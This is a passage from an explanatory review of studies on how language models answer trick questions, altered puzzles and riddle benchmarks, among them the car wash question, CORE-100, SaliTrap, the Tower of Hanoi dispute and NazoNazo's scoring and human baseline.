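A cleaner test would change the prompt only by adding one sentence, such as "This may differ from a well-known puzzle". It should also include the genuine riddles, because a warning that reduces false alarms could make a model reject a trick answer when it is correct. Telling a model to look for hints can have the opposite effect, making it find hints that aren't there.

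### Thinking modes and newer models

Whether thinking helps with altered puzzles is still unclear. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o failed, while GPT-4o solved only three that o3 failed. But these are different models, so the gap may reflect more than the extra reasoning. The same caveat applies to the results from Malek and colleagues, where o3 did best on the 97 altered puzzles, at 74.2%. On the smaller set of 64, however, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 36%, against 53% for the ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash. PuzzleTrivial provides a better comparison because it tests four models with thinking switched on and off, and three of them did much worse with it on.

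Cutting the thinking short can also hurt accuracy. When Jang and colleagues forced Qwen3-32B to stop after 2,000 tokens on the AIME problems, its accuracy rose from 30% to 51% on the altered problems but fell from 73% to 29% on the originals. The model had less time to return to the familiar solution, but also less time to solve problems that really were hard.

These puzzle studies used models released by early 2026. The closest evidence on later models comes from physics. *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) tests models on problems where changed conditions make a familiar formula invalid. With thinking off, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and MiniMax-M3 scored 12 to 32 points lower on these problems than on problems where the formula applied. On a separate set of altered benchmark problems, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 showed no detectable loss. Thinking reduced the gap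 for Gemma 4 31B from 28 points to 13 but widened it for three smaller models. Newer models can evidently still misapply a familiar solution, but how often depends on the problems.

Even comparing the same model with thinking on and off needs care, because a model may still reason when thinking is off. *Thinking Inertia: LLMs Keep Thinking When Told Not To* (2026) measures how often the thinking part of a response is really empty and how often a model still writes out inferences. For riddles, the most useful next experiment would be to give Fascendini and colleagues' 60 questions to current models with thinking off and on, and check both sets of responses for reasoning. With ten repetitions, that would take 1,200 short queries per model.

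## Ordinary questions with an unstated catch

Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? They should drive, because the car has to be there. On 15 February 2026, a Mastodon user posted this question with replies from four chat assistants (Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral), all of which recommended walking. The question soon spread across social media.

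In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model the car wash question and required it to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On the first attempt, 42 chose walking. When Wunderlich asked each model ten more times, five always chose driving and 33 never did. Models that wrongly chose walking gave similar reasons, that 50 metres is a short distance and that walking saves fuel.

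### How the question differs from a riddle

The reader solves the samurai riddle by finding a second meaning in its wording. In the car wash question, every word has its plain meaning, but the answer depends on an unstated requirement, and readers go wrong by overlooking it. A stumper also depends on what the text leaves out, but readers get it wrong by assuming something false, such as that an empty bag contains potatoes.

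This makes the car wash question the clearest case of answering the surface question. "Walk" is good advice for covering 50 metres if one ignores the wish to wash the car. Nothing marks the question as a riddle, but a model only has to check whether walking would get the car washed. A failed search for a clever solution is therefore an unlikely explanation for a wrong answer.

A model can also get the right answer for a reason unrelated to the catch. Perplexity's Sonar chose driving on Wunderlich's first attempt, but its stated reason was that walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In the ten repeats, it gave the same argument but chose walking every time.

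### Which part of a prompt corrects the answer

*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) investigates why InterviewMate, a program that coaches people during job interviews, answered "drive" when models on their own answered "walk". InterviewMate's prompt had several layers, so Jo tested different combinations of them on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 20 trials per combination and the distance changed to 100 metres.

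| What the prompt added to the question | Correct first answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| A role as an expert adviser | 0 |
| Role and user profile | 6 |
| Role and STAR | 17 |
| Role, STAR and user profile | 19 |
| Role, STAR, user profile and background | 20 |

The profile described a user at home with her Honda Civic parked in the driveway. STAR, a framework for answering interview questions, required the model to set out the Situation, Task, Action and Result in that order. The background layer added details such as a recent road trip.

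STAR gave the model no new facts, yet it helped much more than the profile. Jo argues that it helped because the Task line makes the model state the goal before it answers. When the prompt contained only the role and STAR, the Task line was mainly about the car in the 17 correct replies and about the person in the three wrong ones. This fits Jo's explanation but doesn't prove it, because a model already leaning towards "drive" would probably write a Task line about the car anyway. A researcher could test the explanation by writing the Task line for the model, once about the car and once about the person.

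Jo also credits the profile with a further 10 points and the background with 5. The sample is too small to support this, since the difference between 17 and 20 correct answers could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23, Fisher's exact test).

Jo (2026) tested the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*. When the prompt contained only the role and STAR, the model answered correctly in all 20 trials, and then in all 100 trials of a larger check. Jo then put the same STAR instruction inside InterviewMate's current prompt, which had grown to more than 60 lines. The model answered correctly in 0 of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

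Jo suspects that instructions such as "Lead with specifics" made the model state its conclusion before it had reasoned. In a separate informal test, one reply opened with "Short answer: Walk", then noted that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving. Jo's explanation is plausible, but the long prompt also included instructions to act as a job candidate and keep most answers to 30 to 60 words. Removing only the instructions about leading with the answer would test the explanation better. The follow-up also had no condition without STAR, so the perfect score may be due more to the newer model than to the instruction.

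Jo also searched the replies for signs that the model had noticed the requirement that the car be there. With the second profile, 7 of the 20 replies contained such signs, but only two of those seven counted as recommending driving. The other four correct replies contained no such signs. In this small sample, replies often showed signs of noticing the requirement without recommending driving, or the reverse.

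### How distance pulls the answer

Counting replies shows which answer a model gives but not how strongly it leans towards that answer. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured the lean in seven open-weight models by calculating how likely each was to give WALK or DRIVE as its final answer:

score = log(probability of WALK) − log(probability of DRIVE)

The score is the log-odds of walking over driving, so 0 means the two answers are equally likely and a positive score favours walking. The researchers worded the car wash question in six ways, each with a distance of 100 metres. Six of the seven models gave walking the higher probability in all six wordings, with average scores from 2.2 (odds of about 9 to 1) to 13.8 (about a million to 1). GPT-OSS-120B gave driving the higher probability in all six, with average odds of about 11 to 1.

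Li and colleagues then changed one phrase at a time. Blanking out the distance, making it vague or changing it to 100 km moved every model towards driving. Similar changes to the goal of getting the car washed had a smaller effect in 20 of 21 comparisons, and the direction of the effect varied. The size of the difference depended heavily on the replacement wording, so they treat the result only as a rough sign that distance mattered more than the goal.

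The main test varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 km and used a trip to a coffee shop as a control question. It makes sense to walk to a nearby coffee shop and drive to a distant one, so the coffee score should fall as the distance grows. Driving is always right for the car wash, because the car has to be there. If that requirement determined the answer, the car wash score would be flat and below zero at every distance.

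| Model | Score at 10 m, car wash | Score at 10 m, coffee | First distance at which it preferred driving, car wash | First distance at which it preferred driving, coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +12.8 | +26.7 | 1 km | 10 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +5.0 | +13.8 | 200 m | 1 km |
| Qwen3-14B | +11.8 | +17.8 | 500 m | 3 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +4.9 | +8.4 | 2 km | 5 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +2.4 | +6.1 | 1 km | 3 km |
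| GPT-OSS-20B | +2.7 | +4.6 | 3 km | Never |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.1 | +0.9 | 10 m | 500 m |

The car wash curves all fell with distance, much as the coffee curves did, but from a lower starting point. The car wash made driving more likely, but the models seem to have weighed it against the short distance instead of treating it as decisive. This was true even of GPT-OSS-120B, which was right at every distance. It barely favoured walking even for coffee 10 metres away, so a small shift towards driving was enough to make its answers correct.

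The coffee question is an imperfect control because it also removes the words about washing a car. The lower curves could therefore reflect a loose association between those words and driving rather than any grasp of the requirement. The scores measure immediate answers, since the models wrote no reasoning first. GPT-OSS-20B preferred walking over driving to a coffee shop 100 km away, so these scores may differ a lot from the advice a user would get.

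### Taking the requirement away

A model that always recommends driving will pass the car wash test without taking the car into account. A second question, about going to the car wash to buy a gift card, can detect this because walking is fine for that trip. Li and colleagues built CORE-100, a set of 100 such question pairs. Like riddles with the trick removed, the pairs test whether a model's answer changes when the catch is gone. In one pair, changing a couch to a lamp removes the need for a vehicle.

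They tested ten models in July 2026, with seven attempts per question. The table shows how often five of the models chose the option the requirement calls for, such as driving. The last column covers only the 16 questions most like the car wash one, in which something has to be at the destination.

| | Requirement applies (should be high) | Requirement removed (should be low) | Something must be at the destination (should be high) |
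|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 28% |

All ten models acted on a requirement that was absent more often than they missed one that was present. Opus had a perfect score when the requirement applied, but ranked fourth when both versions were counted. Models missed real requirements mainly in questions where something had to be at the destination. For example, when asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they answered "drive" only 46% of the time on average.

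The pairs also cast doubt on prompts that seem to fix the problem. Li and colleagues tried three general instructions on four models. One told the model to break the goal into steps or resources, much like STAR's Task line. Only one of the 12 combinations of instruction and model reliably improved the model's ability to tell the two versions apart, by 4 points. Jo tested only a question whose correct answer is "drive", so STAR may partly have made Claude favour driving in general. Asking about the gift card with the same prompts would show whether it did.

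Scoring can go wrong in a similar way. Li and colleagues had a model grade answers to versions of questions that lacked the original requirement, but they still gave the grader that requirement. It marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong.

### Salience bias

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, use the term *salience bias* for the broader pattern in which conspicuous details, especially numbers, lead a model to calculate and overlook a condition the task depends on. Their benchmark, SaliTrap, has 1,145 requests that are impossible to carry out but include numbers that suggest a calculation. Examples include carrying water in a slotted spoon, lighting a lighter 50 metres under water, and buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain.

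The right response is to point out the problem instead of producing a plan. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest of the 12 models, at 54.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 45.5%. Eight models scored below 30%. Scores were lower on requests with more irrelevant numbers, which fits salience bias. But the benchmark doesn't measure how often models fail in everyday use, because the team selected requests that a strong model had failed. These requests also differ from the car wash question, where one of the two options works.

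Some models noticed the trap and complied anyway, as GLM-5.1 did in 44.0% of its responses. Wu and colleagues also report that GLM-5.1 complied 86.2% of the time once it had noticed the trap, but this figure leaves out the responses in which it noticed the trap and refused. Including them lowers the rate to roughly 60%. The rate is approximate because the published rates for GLM-5.1 add up to about 107%, although each response should have only one label.

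The team took such responses from four models and asked about the same problems in other ways. Each model corrected more than 90% of these responses when the new prompt revealed the trap or asked about the relevant fact without the original task. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but the wording of the task suppresses it. The result is hardly surprising for these cases, because the models had already noticed the problem the first time. The experiment leaves out the responses that never raised the problem, which made up 29% to 60% of each model's total. Asking about the fact alone after those failures would be a much stronger test.

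Wu and colleagues also gave two models general instructions, such as to check first whether a task was feasible. The instructions raised the scores substantially. But every request in the benchmark was impossible, so the test can't show whether they would also make models object to reasonable requests.

### Misreading the question or failing to use a fact

Wu and colleagues tried the car wash question on Gemini and DeepSeek. One reply called it "trickier than it sounds", then recommended walking unless the person had trouble doing so. The remark may mean that the model detected a possible catch without identifying it, or it may be empty politeness, since it follows "That's a great question". In either case, a coder would be wrong to take it as proof that the model had understood the question.

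In one of Wunderlich's trials, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense only if the car had to go into the car wash anyway, and then chose walking. This resembles a verification failure on a riddle, because the model stated the deciding fact but didn't use it. Jo found something similar in about 10% of the failures in the first study. In about 70%, the model treated the question as purely about distance, and in about 20% it added arguments for walking, such as the benefit to the environment.

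In most of these failures, the model seems to have misread the task by answering a question about distance without considering the purpose of the trip. In a minority, it mentioned the requirement but did not use it. Neither pattern suggests that the models don't know how car washes work. When Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user walked, Sonnet 4.5 corrected 19 of its 20 wrong answers to the bare question. That follow-up nearly gives the answer away, but the model still had to know why walking was a problem. When Li and colleagues added a clause stating the requirement, such as that the couch was too heavy to carry, each of the ten models answered at least 95% of the questions correctly.

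Telling the model that the car wash question is a brainteaser could add to this evidence, but none of these studies tried such a label. The label adds no facts about cars, so if it made the model answer "drive", the model probably knew the requirement but had failed to look for it. A good test would also include the gift card, in case the label simply makes models prefer the less obvious answer.

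### What a sincere asker might mean

IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* reports that some people blamed the question for being unclear. This defence has some force, because someone whose dirty car is at home has little reason to ask whether to drive it to the car wash. A helpful reader might therefore wonder whether the car is already there, or whether the person wants to see how long the queue is. Claude Opus 4.5 told Wunderlich to walk to the car wash and then drive the car through it, which is sensible advice if the car is already there.

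But the typical wrong answer is about fuel and short distances, with no mention of where the car might be. Jo's user profile also removed this ambiguity by placing the car in the driveway, and Sonnet 4.5 still got 14 of 20 answers wrong. A model that was unsure could answer "Drive, unless the car is already there", which would avoid the constant clarifying questions that the IBM researchers say would annoy users.

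The company Rapidata put the question to 10,000 people for Wunderlich, with the same two options, and 71.5% chose driving. Only seven of the 53 models did better over ten attempts. Rapidata didn't ask for reasons, so the 28.5% who chose walking may have answered carelessly or had another situation in mind.

The trained raters who checked CORE-100 did much better, choosing the required option 96.5% of the time when the requirement applied. This figure is biased upward because Li and colleagues kept only questions on which the raters largely agreed. They dropped 15 scenarios that failed the checks even after a rewrite, including the car wash question from their earlier benchmark. That question may have failed because of the version without the requirement, so its removal doesn't show that the raters disagreed about driving to get a car washed.

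### Newer models and a famous question

The question is now so well known that a correct answer from a newer model is weak evidence that the model worked out the requirement. Marina Danilevsky, a researcher at IBM, says that models have since learned it. In one session of Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll*, which puts a question to many models at once, 36 of 49 votes were for walking, but the session is undated. In another Opper session, Claude Opus 4.8 chose driving and explained that the car had to be there. In a third, Sonar Pro gave the right answer but mentioned the "AI car wash test", so it had evidently come across the solution.

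Less familiar questions are more informative. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) asked eight models 100 questions with various catches, including whether to walk or drive to the return lot when returning a rental car. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, answering 80.3% correctly when it could reason at length first. Rewording the famous question helps less and can make it less clear. *The Carwash Test, Part II* says only that the car is dirty and the car wash is 100 feet away, so the reader also has to infer that someone wants to wash the car.

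CORE-100 provides the most recent controlled results, which cover no model released after July 2026. Failure rates varied widely among the models tested. On the 16 questions most like the car wash one, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no errors, while GPT-5.4 got more than half of its attempts wrong.

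## When the test's set-up causes the failure

Some abilities that language models seemed to lack appeared when researchers ran the test differently. The apparent failures occurred because the models had less preparation than the people they were compared with, or because the question, the answer format or the scoring hid what they could do, rather than because they overlooked a trick in the question.

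### Practice that only the people had

One early case concerns sentences with one clause inside another, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty." The verb "holds" must agree with "man", not the nearer "cabinets", and "are" must agree with "keys". Earlier researchers had found that models handled the hardest of these sentences less reliably than people did. In *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* (2023), Andrew Lampinen pointed out that the people had received instructions and training, while the models had answered zero-shot.

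Lampinen gave large models a short prompt with much less material than the human training. The models then did better than the people had, and handled deeper nesting than anyone had tested on people. He also reanalysed the human data and found that people may have started out no better than chance on the hardest sentences. The prompt may have taught the models something as well as explaining the task, but the human training also did both.

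### Asking what is likely instead of what is certain

In one test story, Jill has just put up new curtains. Her friend Lisa visits, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will get new ones. The question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. The expected answer is no, because the story is about a *faux pas*, a remark that offends by accident.

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4 did much worse than people on such stories. Yet of 349 responses from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, only two gave the opposite answer, that the speaker knew. In nearly all the errors, the models replied that the story did not give enough information to be sure.

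The researchers then asked whether the speaker more likely knew or didn't know, and GPT-4 answered every item correctly. It could evidently draw the inference but had not given it in its first answer. That answer was also defensible as a literal reading, since the story never states what Lisa knew.

A model that always assumed ignorance would also have earned the perfect score, because "didn't know" was always the right answer. The researchers therefore wrote new stories in which the remark suggested that the speaker knew, suggested that they didn't, or gave no clue. GPT-4's answers changed with the version, as people's did. LLaMA2-70B had beaten people on the original test, but its answers did not differ reliably between the stories that suggested knowledge and those that gave no clue. The original test had understated GPT-4's ability and probably overstated LLaMA2-70B's.

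### Demands that weigh more on small models

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, borrow from research on children the idea of a *task demand*, a part of a task that adds difficulty unrelated to the ability being tested. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder without adding a task demand, because the extra difficulty is still arithmetic. Turning the sums into stories does add one, because the child must also understand the story.

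Researchers gave 13 open models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, high-demand and low-demand versions of the same tests. In one item, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, although $3 is the tempting answer. In the high-demand version, the model had to write the answer. In the low-demand version, the researchers only checked whether the model gave the correct answer a higher probability than the tempting one. For grammar, they asked the model which of two sentences was more correct in the high-demand version, and compared the probabilities it gave the two sentences in the low-demand version.

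The gap between the two methods was larger in smaller models for number patterns, word prediction and grammar. A low score on a demanding test is therefore weaker evidence of inability in a small model than in a large one.

The effect was not statistically significant for problems like the chair and coat, which are the most riddle-like of the four types. On these problems, the larger models strongly preferred the tempting but wrong answer even when the researchers compared only two options, so an easier answer format couldn't help them.

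### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known dispute about test design since then concerns puzzles that need long lists of moves. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reported that reasoning models fail completely once a puzzle passes a certain size. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight.

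The models had to write out every move, and a program checked the list. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking was almost perfect on five disks. With eight or more, the solutions it tried in its reasoning trace were almost never correct. It also failed River Crossing, a much shorter puzzle whose solution takes only 11 crossings with three actor-agent pairs. The actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless their own agent is present.

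Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the experiment was at fault. The strongest objection was that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) states that a puzzle can be solved only if the boat holds at least four people or the number of pairs is at most one less than twice the boat's capacity. The boat in the larger puzzles held three, so six or more pairs could not cross. A model that correctly called such a puzzle impossible would have scored zero.

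Lawsen also argued that the models reached the token limit or stopped early to save space. At about 10 tokens per move, a solution for 12 disks needs roughly 41,000 tokens and one for 13 needs 82,000, which exceeds the limit of 64,000. In another person's replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. The models were highly accurate, though Lawsen acknowledges running too few trials for firm statistics.

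Shojaee and colleagues responded with a revised version that dropped the Tower of Hanoi results above 12 disks and the River Crossing results for six or more pairs. They kept the main conclusion because the models had already failed on smaller puzzles. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40, long before the output limit. Giving the models the solution method in the prompt did not help.

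Claude's error rate per move must have risen with the size of the puzzle, because a constant rate of small slips can't explain the collapse. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would complete 73% of five-disk puzzles (0.99³¹) but only 8% of eight-disk ones (0.99²⁵⁵). But Claude was almost perfect on five disks. If that means 97%, it made a mistake on about one move in a thousand, and at that rate it would still solve about 78% of eight-disk puzzles. Slips at either rate also can't explain the failure on 11 crossings.

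Writing the program that Lawsen requested tests a different skill from working through the moves. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so a model can recall the program without being able to follow it by hand through 255 moves. Both results can be right if the models know the method but make mistakes when carrying it out. Shojaee and colleagues wanted to test whether models could carry out the method, and they compare their ban on tools to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand.

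Later tests support parts of both positions. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* found that models still had trouble with Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they worked in smaller steps, but could solve River Crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs once the puzzles were solvable. The River Crossing result doesn't show that the models could have solved the harder puzzle with three pairs and two seats, because puzzles that large need a boat with at least four seats, and four seats make them easy. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and nobody leaves their partner.

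*BeyondBench* (2025) describes a plain error that occurred well before any output limit. A small model, Qwen3-4B, solved the first 22 moves of a seven-disk puzzle correctly, then illegally put disk 5 on disk 3. It made more illegal moves and ended its solution at move 63 as if complete, although the puzzle needs 127 moves.

*LEAD* (2026) gives the model the best strategy in the prompt and asks it to write each move and the resulting position. A researcher could then tell whether the model picked the wrong move or lost track of the disks. In one condition, the model sees only the current position and makes a single move, so it doesn't have to write a long list of moves.

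The criticism of the impossible puzzles was right, and output limits could have affected the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles. Neither objection explains the failures at eight disks or three pairs. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so failures at those sizes are weak evidence of what current models can do.

### A rule in the prompt that the scoring ignored

NazoNazo's prompt tells models that any unnecessary explanation will make an answer incorrect. But according to the first version of *The Nazonazo Benchmark* (Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), the scoring did not penalise models for breaking the format rules. A response counted as correct if it contained any accepted answer, even within a full sentence or followed by a forbidden full stop.

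So format violations probably explain very few of the failures in that version. The rule could still have lowered scores by leaving non-reasoning models little space to work out an answer. Lawsen found a similar mismatch in one of the Apple puzzles, where models were told to find the shortest solution but the checking program accepted any valid one. In both tests, models that followed the instructions had to meet a requirement that the scoring did not check.

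Searching for an accepted answer inside the response can also be too lenient. If the answer were パン ("bread"), a response of フライパン ("frying pan") would match it, and so would a list of ten guesses that included bread. Such lists should be rare because the prompt requires a single short answer.

Mizumoto and colleagues say that only one or two of each model's correct answers were coincidences, which they consider negligible. That is true for a model that solved 60 riddles, but for a model that solved ten, one or two answers are 10% to 20% of the score.

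The team also does not explain how it found accepted answer variants for 81 of the 201 riddles. It says the variants came from the pilot study, which covered only the other 120. If the lists for those 81 riddles were shorter, models would have lost marks for correct answers in an unexpected form. The loss was probably small, because the team reports finding very few creative correct answers after the pilot.

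### Why the reported averages differ

The two versions of the paper give different population-level accuracies. The first gives 14.6% for non-reasoning models and 26.9% for reasoning models, while the later one gives 9.42% and 19.25%. The paper does not explain the change.

The first pair comes from a Bayesian mixed model, which treats the tested models and riddles as samples from larger populations. It estimates how much models vary in ability and riddles in difficulty, then calculates an average over both. That estimate can differ from the average of the observed scores, especially when many riddles defeat nearly every model. The observed averages on the 120 shared riddles did not change between versions, so the new figures probably reflect a different calculation rather than different answers. The later gap of 9.8 points is also close to the 9.6-point gap between the observed averages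 on all 201 riddles in the first version. Confirming this guess would require rerunning the team's published code.

In the first version, reasoning models answered correctly 26.9% of the time, about 1.8 times the 14.6% rate of the other models. Mizumoto and colleagues conclude that these models were about 4.6 times more likely to answer correctly, but that figure comes from an odds ratio of 4.65. The ratio compares the odds of success rather than the probability, and it applies to a given riddle after accounting for differences between individual models. Reasoning models do better in both versions, but by much less than a factor of 4.6.

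### Riddles with several valid answers

An answer key can also be wrong because a riddle has more solutions than its writer intended. *Riddle Quest* (Parasa, Diwan and Srinivasa, 2026) describes a program that generates riddles from facts about an object or idea and then lists everything in its dictionary that fits the clues. The paper reports a median of 3.1 possible answers per riddle, though this may be an average, since a median of whole numbers can't be 3.1. Metaphorical and poetic riddles tended to have more answers than descriptive ones.

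When asked for all possible answers to 20 of the riddles, a language model found 56% of the listed answers on average. It often treated a riddle as if it had only one answer. It also gave plausible answers that were not on the list.

Suppose every riddle in a test has three equally good answers, but the answer key lists only one. A solver that always finds a valid answer, and is equally likely to find any of the three, would score about 33% even though all its answers were correct.

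The risk of marking a reasonable answer wrong is probably smaller for NazoNazo. A riddle that asks which character is left when a person leaves 侍 has far fewer possible answers than one that asks what has hands but cannot clap. In later versions, Mizumoto and colleagues plan to send plausible answers outside the key to two reviewers, who must check that each answer satisfies every part of the question and uses only everyday knowledge. This would catch valid answers that nobody had foreseen, provided the reviewers judged people's and models' answers by the same standard.

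### Choosing an answer or finding one

Multiple choice avoids unforeseen answers, but it changes what the test measures. *CC-Riddle* (Xu, Zhang and Wan, 2022) collects more than 27,000 riddles whose answers are single Chinese characters. Most of the riddles describe the parts of the character, much as the samurai riddle does. The table shows how two early chat models did on 5,411 of them.

| | Four options, wrong ones random | Four options, wrong ones from similar riddles | Free answer |
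|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 41.5% | 40.2% | 0.39% |
| ChatGLM | 27.1% | 22.8% | 0.13% |

ChatGLM scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. ChatGPT scored 41.5%, which is what it would get if it solved about 22% of the riddles and guessed the rest. Without answer options, however, it produced the right character for only about 21 riddles in the whole set.

Answer options let a model check whether each character fits the clues instead of having to find the right one among thousands. Removing a demand makes a test fairer if the demand is unrelated to the ability being tested, as when Hu and Frank's grammar test requires a model to put a judgement into words. But finding the second reading is most of what a riddle is meant to test, so removing that step makes the test easier without making it fairer.

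These models are far out of date, but better models wouldn't fix a problem with the riddles. One of the human solvers still couldn't understand 31 of 100 sampled riddles after seeing the answers, and a language model had written 12 of those 31. We can't infer anything about a solver from its failure on an unintelligible riddle.

### Why so many people scored 0 or 20

NazoNazo's human baseline of 52.9% also depends on the set-up. Each person was given 20 riddles, and the most common score was 20, followed by 0. Mizumoto and colleagues see this as a sign of insight, with one group of people who are good at such riddles and another who are not. They note that scores on rebus puzzles, which represent words with pictures and letters, also have two peaks.

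Insight theory predicts that a solver will tend to get an individual riddle suddenly or not at all, but this doesn't imply that a person will solve all 20 or none. Someone who can solve 90% of riddles like these would get 20 out of 20 only 12% of the time. A peak at exactly 20 therefore requires many people who almost never miss. Some of them might be experienced solvers, who know the usual tricks and can try each in turn.

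Looking up the answers would produce the same peak. The riddles came from a website that puts the answers on separate pages. The team notes that this makes it hard to collect question-and-answer pairs automatically, but a person can reach an answer just by clicking. Some models with web search scored close to the human average, so searching evidently helped.

Lack of effort would explain the other peak. Each participant received 33 yen (about 20 US cents) for answering 20 riddles that the website rates as high-school level. Anyone who typed nonsense to collect the payment would have scored 0.

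The paper reports no check on whether people looked up answers or made little effort, so its design doesn't rule out either. The exact instructions are in a separate file, but even if they forbade searching, that wouldn't show that people obeyed.

The statistical test for two groups could show that the groups exist, but not why. It also has a technical weakness, because the team estimated each person's ability with a type of logistic regression that gives no finite estimate for someone who gets everything right or everything wrong. Without a correction, which the paper does not mention, the software returns extreme values for those people, and these can look like a separate group.

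The 126 people gave about 1,333 correct answers in total. To show how much this could affect the baseline, the table gives the average after removing hypothetical numbers of people with perfect or zero scores.

| People removed | Average of the rest |
|---|---|
| None | 52.9% |
| 20 who looked up every answer | 44.0% |
| 20 who made no effort | 62.9% |
| Both groups | 54.2% |

The human baseline could thus be several points too high or too low. An error of that size matters for a model near the human average, such as GPT-5, but less for the average reasoning model, which scored 17.6%. For the true human average to be that low, about 54 of the 126 people would have had to look up all their answers.

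Mizumoto and colleagues plan to ask future participants how familiar they are with riddles. This would help test whether the two peaks reflect experience, but it wouldn't reveal who had looked up the answers online. Newly written riddles would, because their answers aren't online. If the people with perfect scores on the old riddles did equally well on the new ones, that would show real skill. Recording the time spent on each riddle would help identify people who made no effort.

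Other studies show how much these choices matter. Strachan and colleagues paid participants £12 an hour and excluded 13 people who appeared to have used language models or had not answered the questions. In Xu and colleagues' closed-book test, three people tried the same 100 riddles and solved 18, 38 and 65, but the person who solved 65 had discussed some of the riddles with workmates.

### What equal conditions would require

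In *The Black Stories Experiment*, Smid, Rademaker and colleagues took care to treat people and GPT-4 alike. Players had to work out the story behind a mysterious death by asking yes-or-no questions. Both the people and GPT-4 received the same written rules and played by text message, and the people already knew the game. The researchers altered all 12 stories so that GPT-4 could not simply remember them.

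GPT-4 needed 46 questions on average, compared with 45 for people. It also received more hints, 4.2 per story compared with 2.7 for people. After counting each hint as six questions, the researchers found no significant difference between the groups. But with only 48 games to compare, the result is compatible with GPT-4 needing up to about 25 more questions than people.

The hints show how hard it is to make conditions equal. People could ask for a hint. GPT-4 never asked, which the researchers put down to a limitation of language models, so the experimenters decided when to give it one. However, the shared rules don't mention hints. People received additional instructions saying hints were available, and the paper doesn't report telling GPT-4 the same. GPT-4 may never have asked because it didn't know it could.

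NazoNazo's conditions differed in more ways:

| | People | Models in the main study |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | In a separate file | A riddle label, a ban on explanations and rules about the form of the answer |
| Number of riddles | 20 per person | One per prompt |
| Web search | No reported check | Excluded from the main results |
| Scoring | By hand | Automatic search for an accepted answer |

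To make the instructions equal, the team would have to tell both groups that the questions are riddles and whether they may search, and give them the same rules and examples. Models would also need to see 20 riddles in one conversation, since people may improve as they go. The same graders should mark all the answers without knowing who gave them.

Even identical wording can affect people and models differently. A person told to "Write only the answer" can still split characters on a piece of paper first, but a non-reasoning model has nowhere to do this before it answers. To give the model a comparable chance, the prompt should let it write out its working and then mark its final answer.

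## How to check that a benchmark measures the intended ability

Testing people and models under the same conditions makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show what the test measures. If most of the riddles depend on rare words, the test will compare their vocabularies instead of the intended ability.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how benchmark designers handle this problem in *Measuring what Matters*. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and selected 445 that introduced or substantially changed a language-model benchmark, which 29 specialists reviewed. The designers defined what they wanted to measure in 78.2% of the papers, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. NazoNazo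 is a careful benchmark by these standards, since it has confidence intervals and a human baseline, which only 32.4% of the reviewed papers had.

The percentages are approximate because two reviewers of the same paper often disagreed. On 46 papers that the team reviewed twice, agreement corrected for chance averaged 0.52.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Designers should define the ability, measure only that ability, choose representative items, report the limits of any reused data, prepare for the benchmark leaking into training data, use statistics, analyse errors and justify the benchmark's validity. They apply the list to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its creators say the difficulty comes from both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, so Bean and colleagues recommend finding out how much each skill contributes. A riddle benchmark has the same problem,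 because its scores can depend on both recognising a riddle and solving it.

### Four kinds of evidence

*Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) summarises American testing standards, which define validity as how well evidence and theory support a particular interpretation and use of test scores. The same scores can therefore be valid for one claim but not for another. For example, NazoNazo's main scores are evidence of how well models solve riddles, but not of how well they recognise them.

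Four kinds of evidence are especially useful for riddles:

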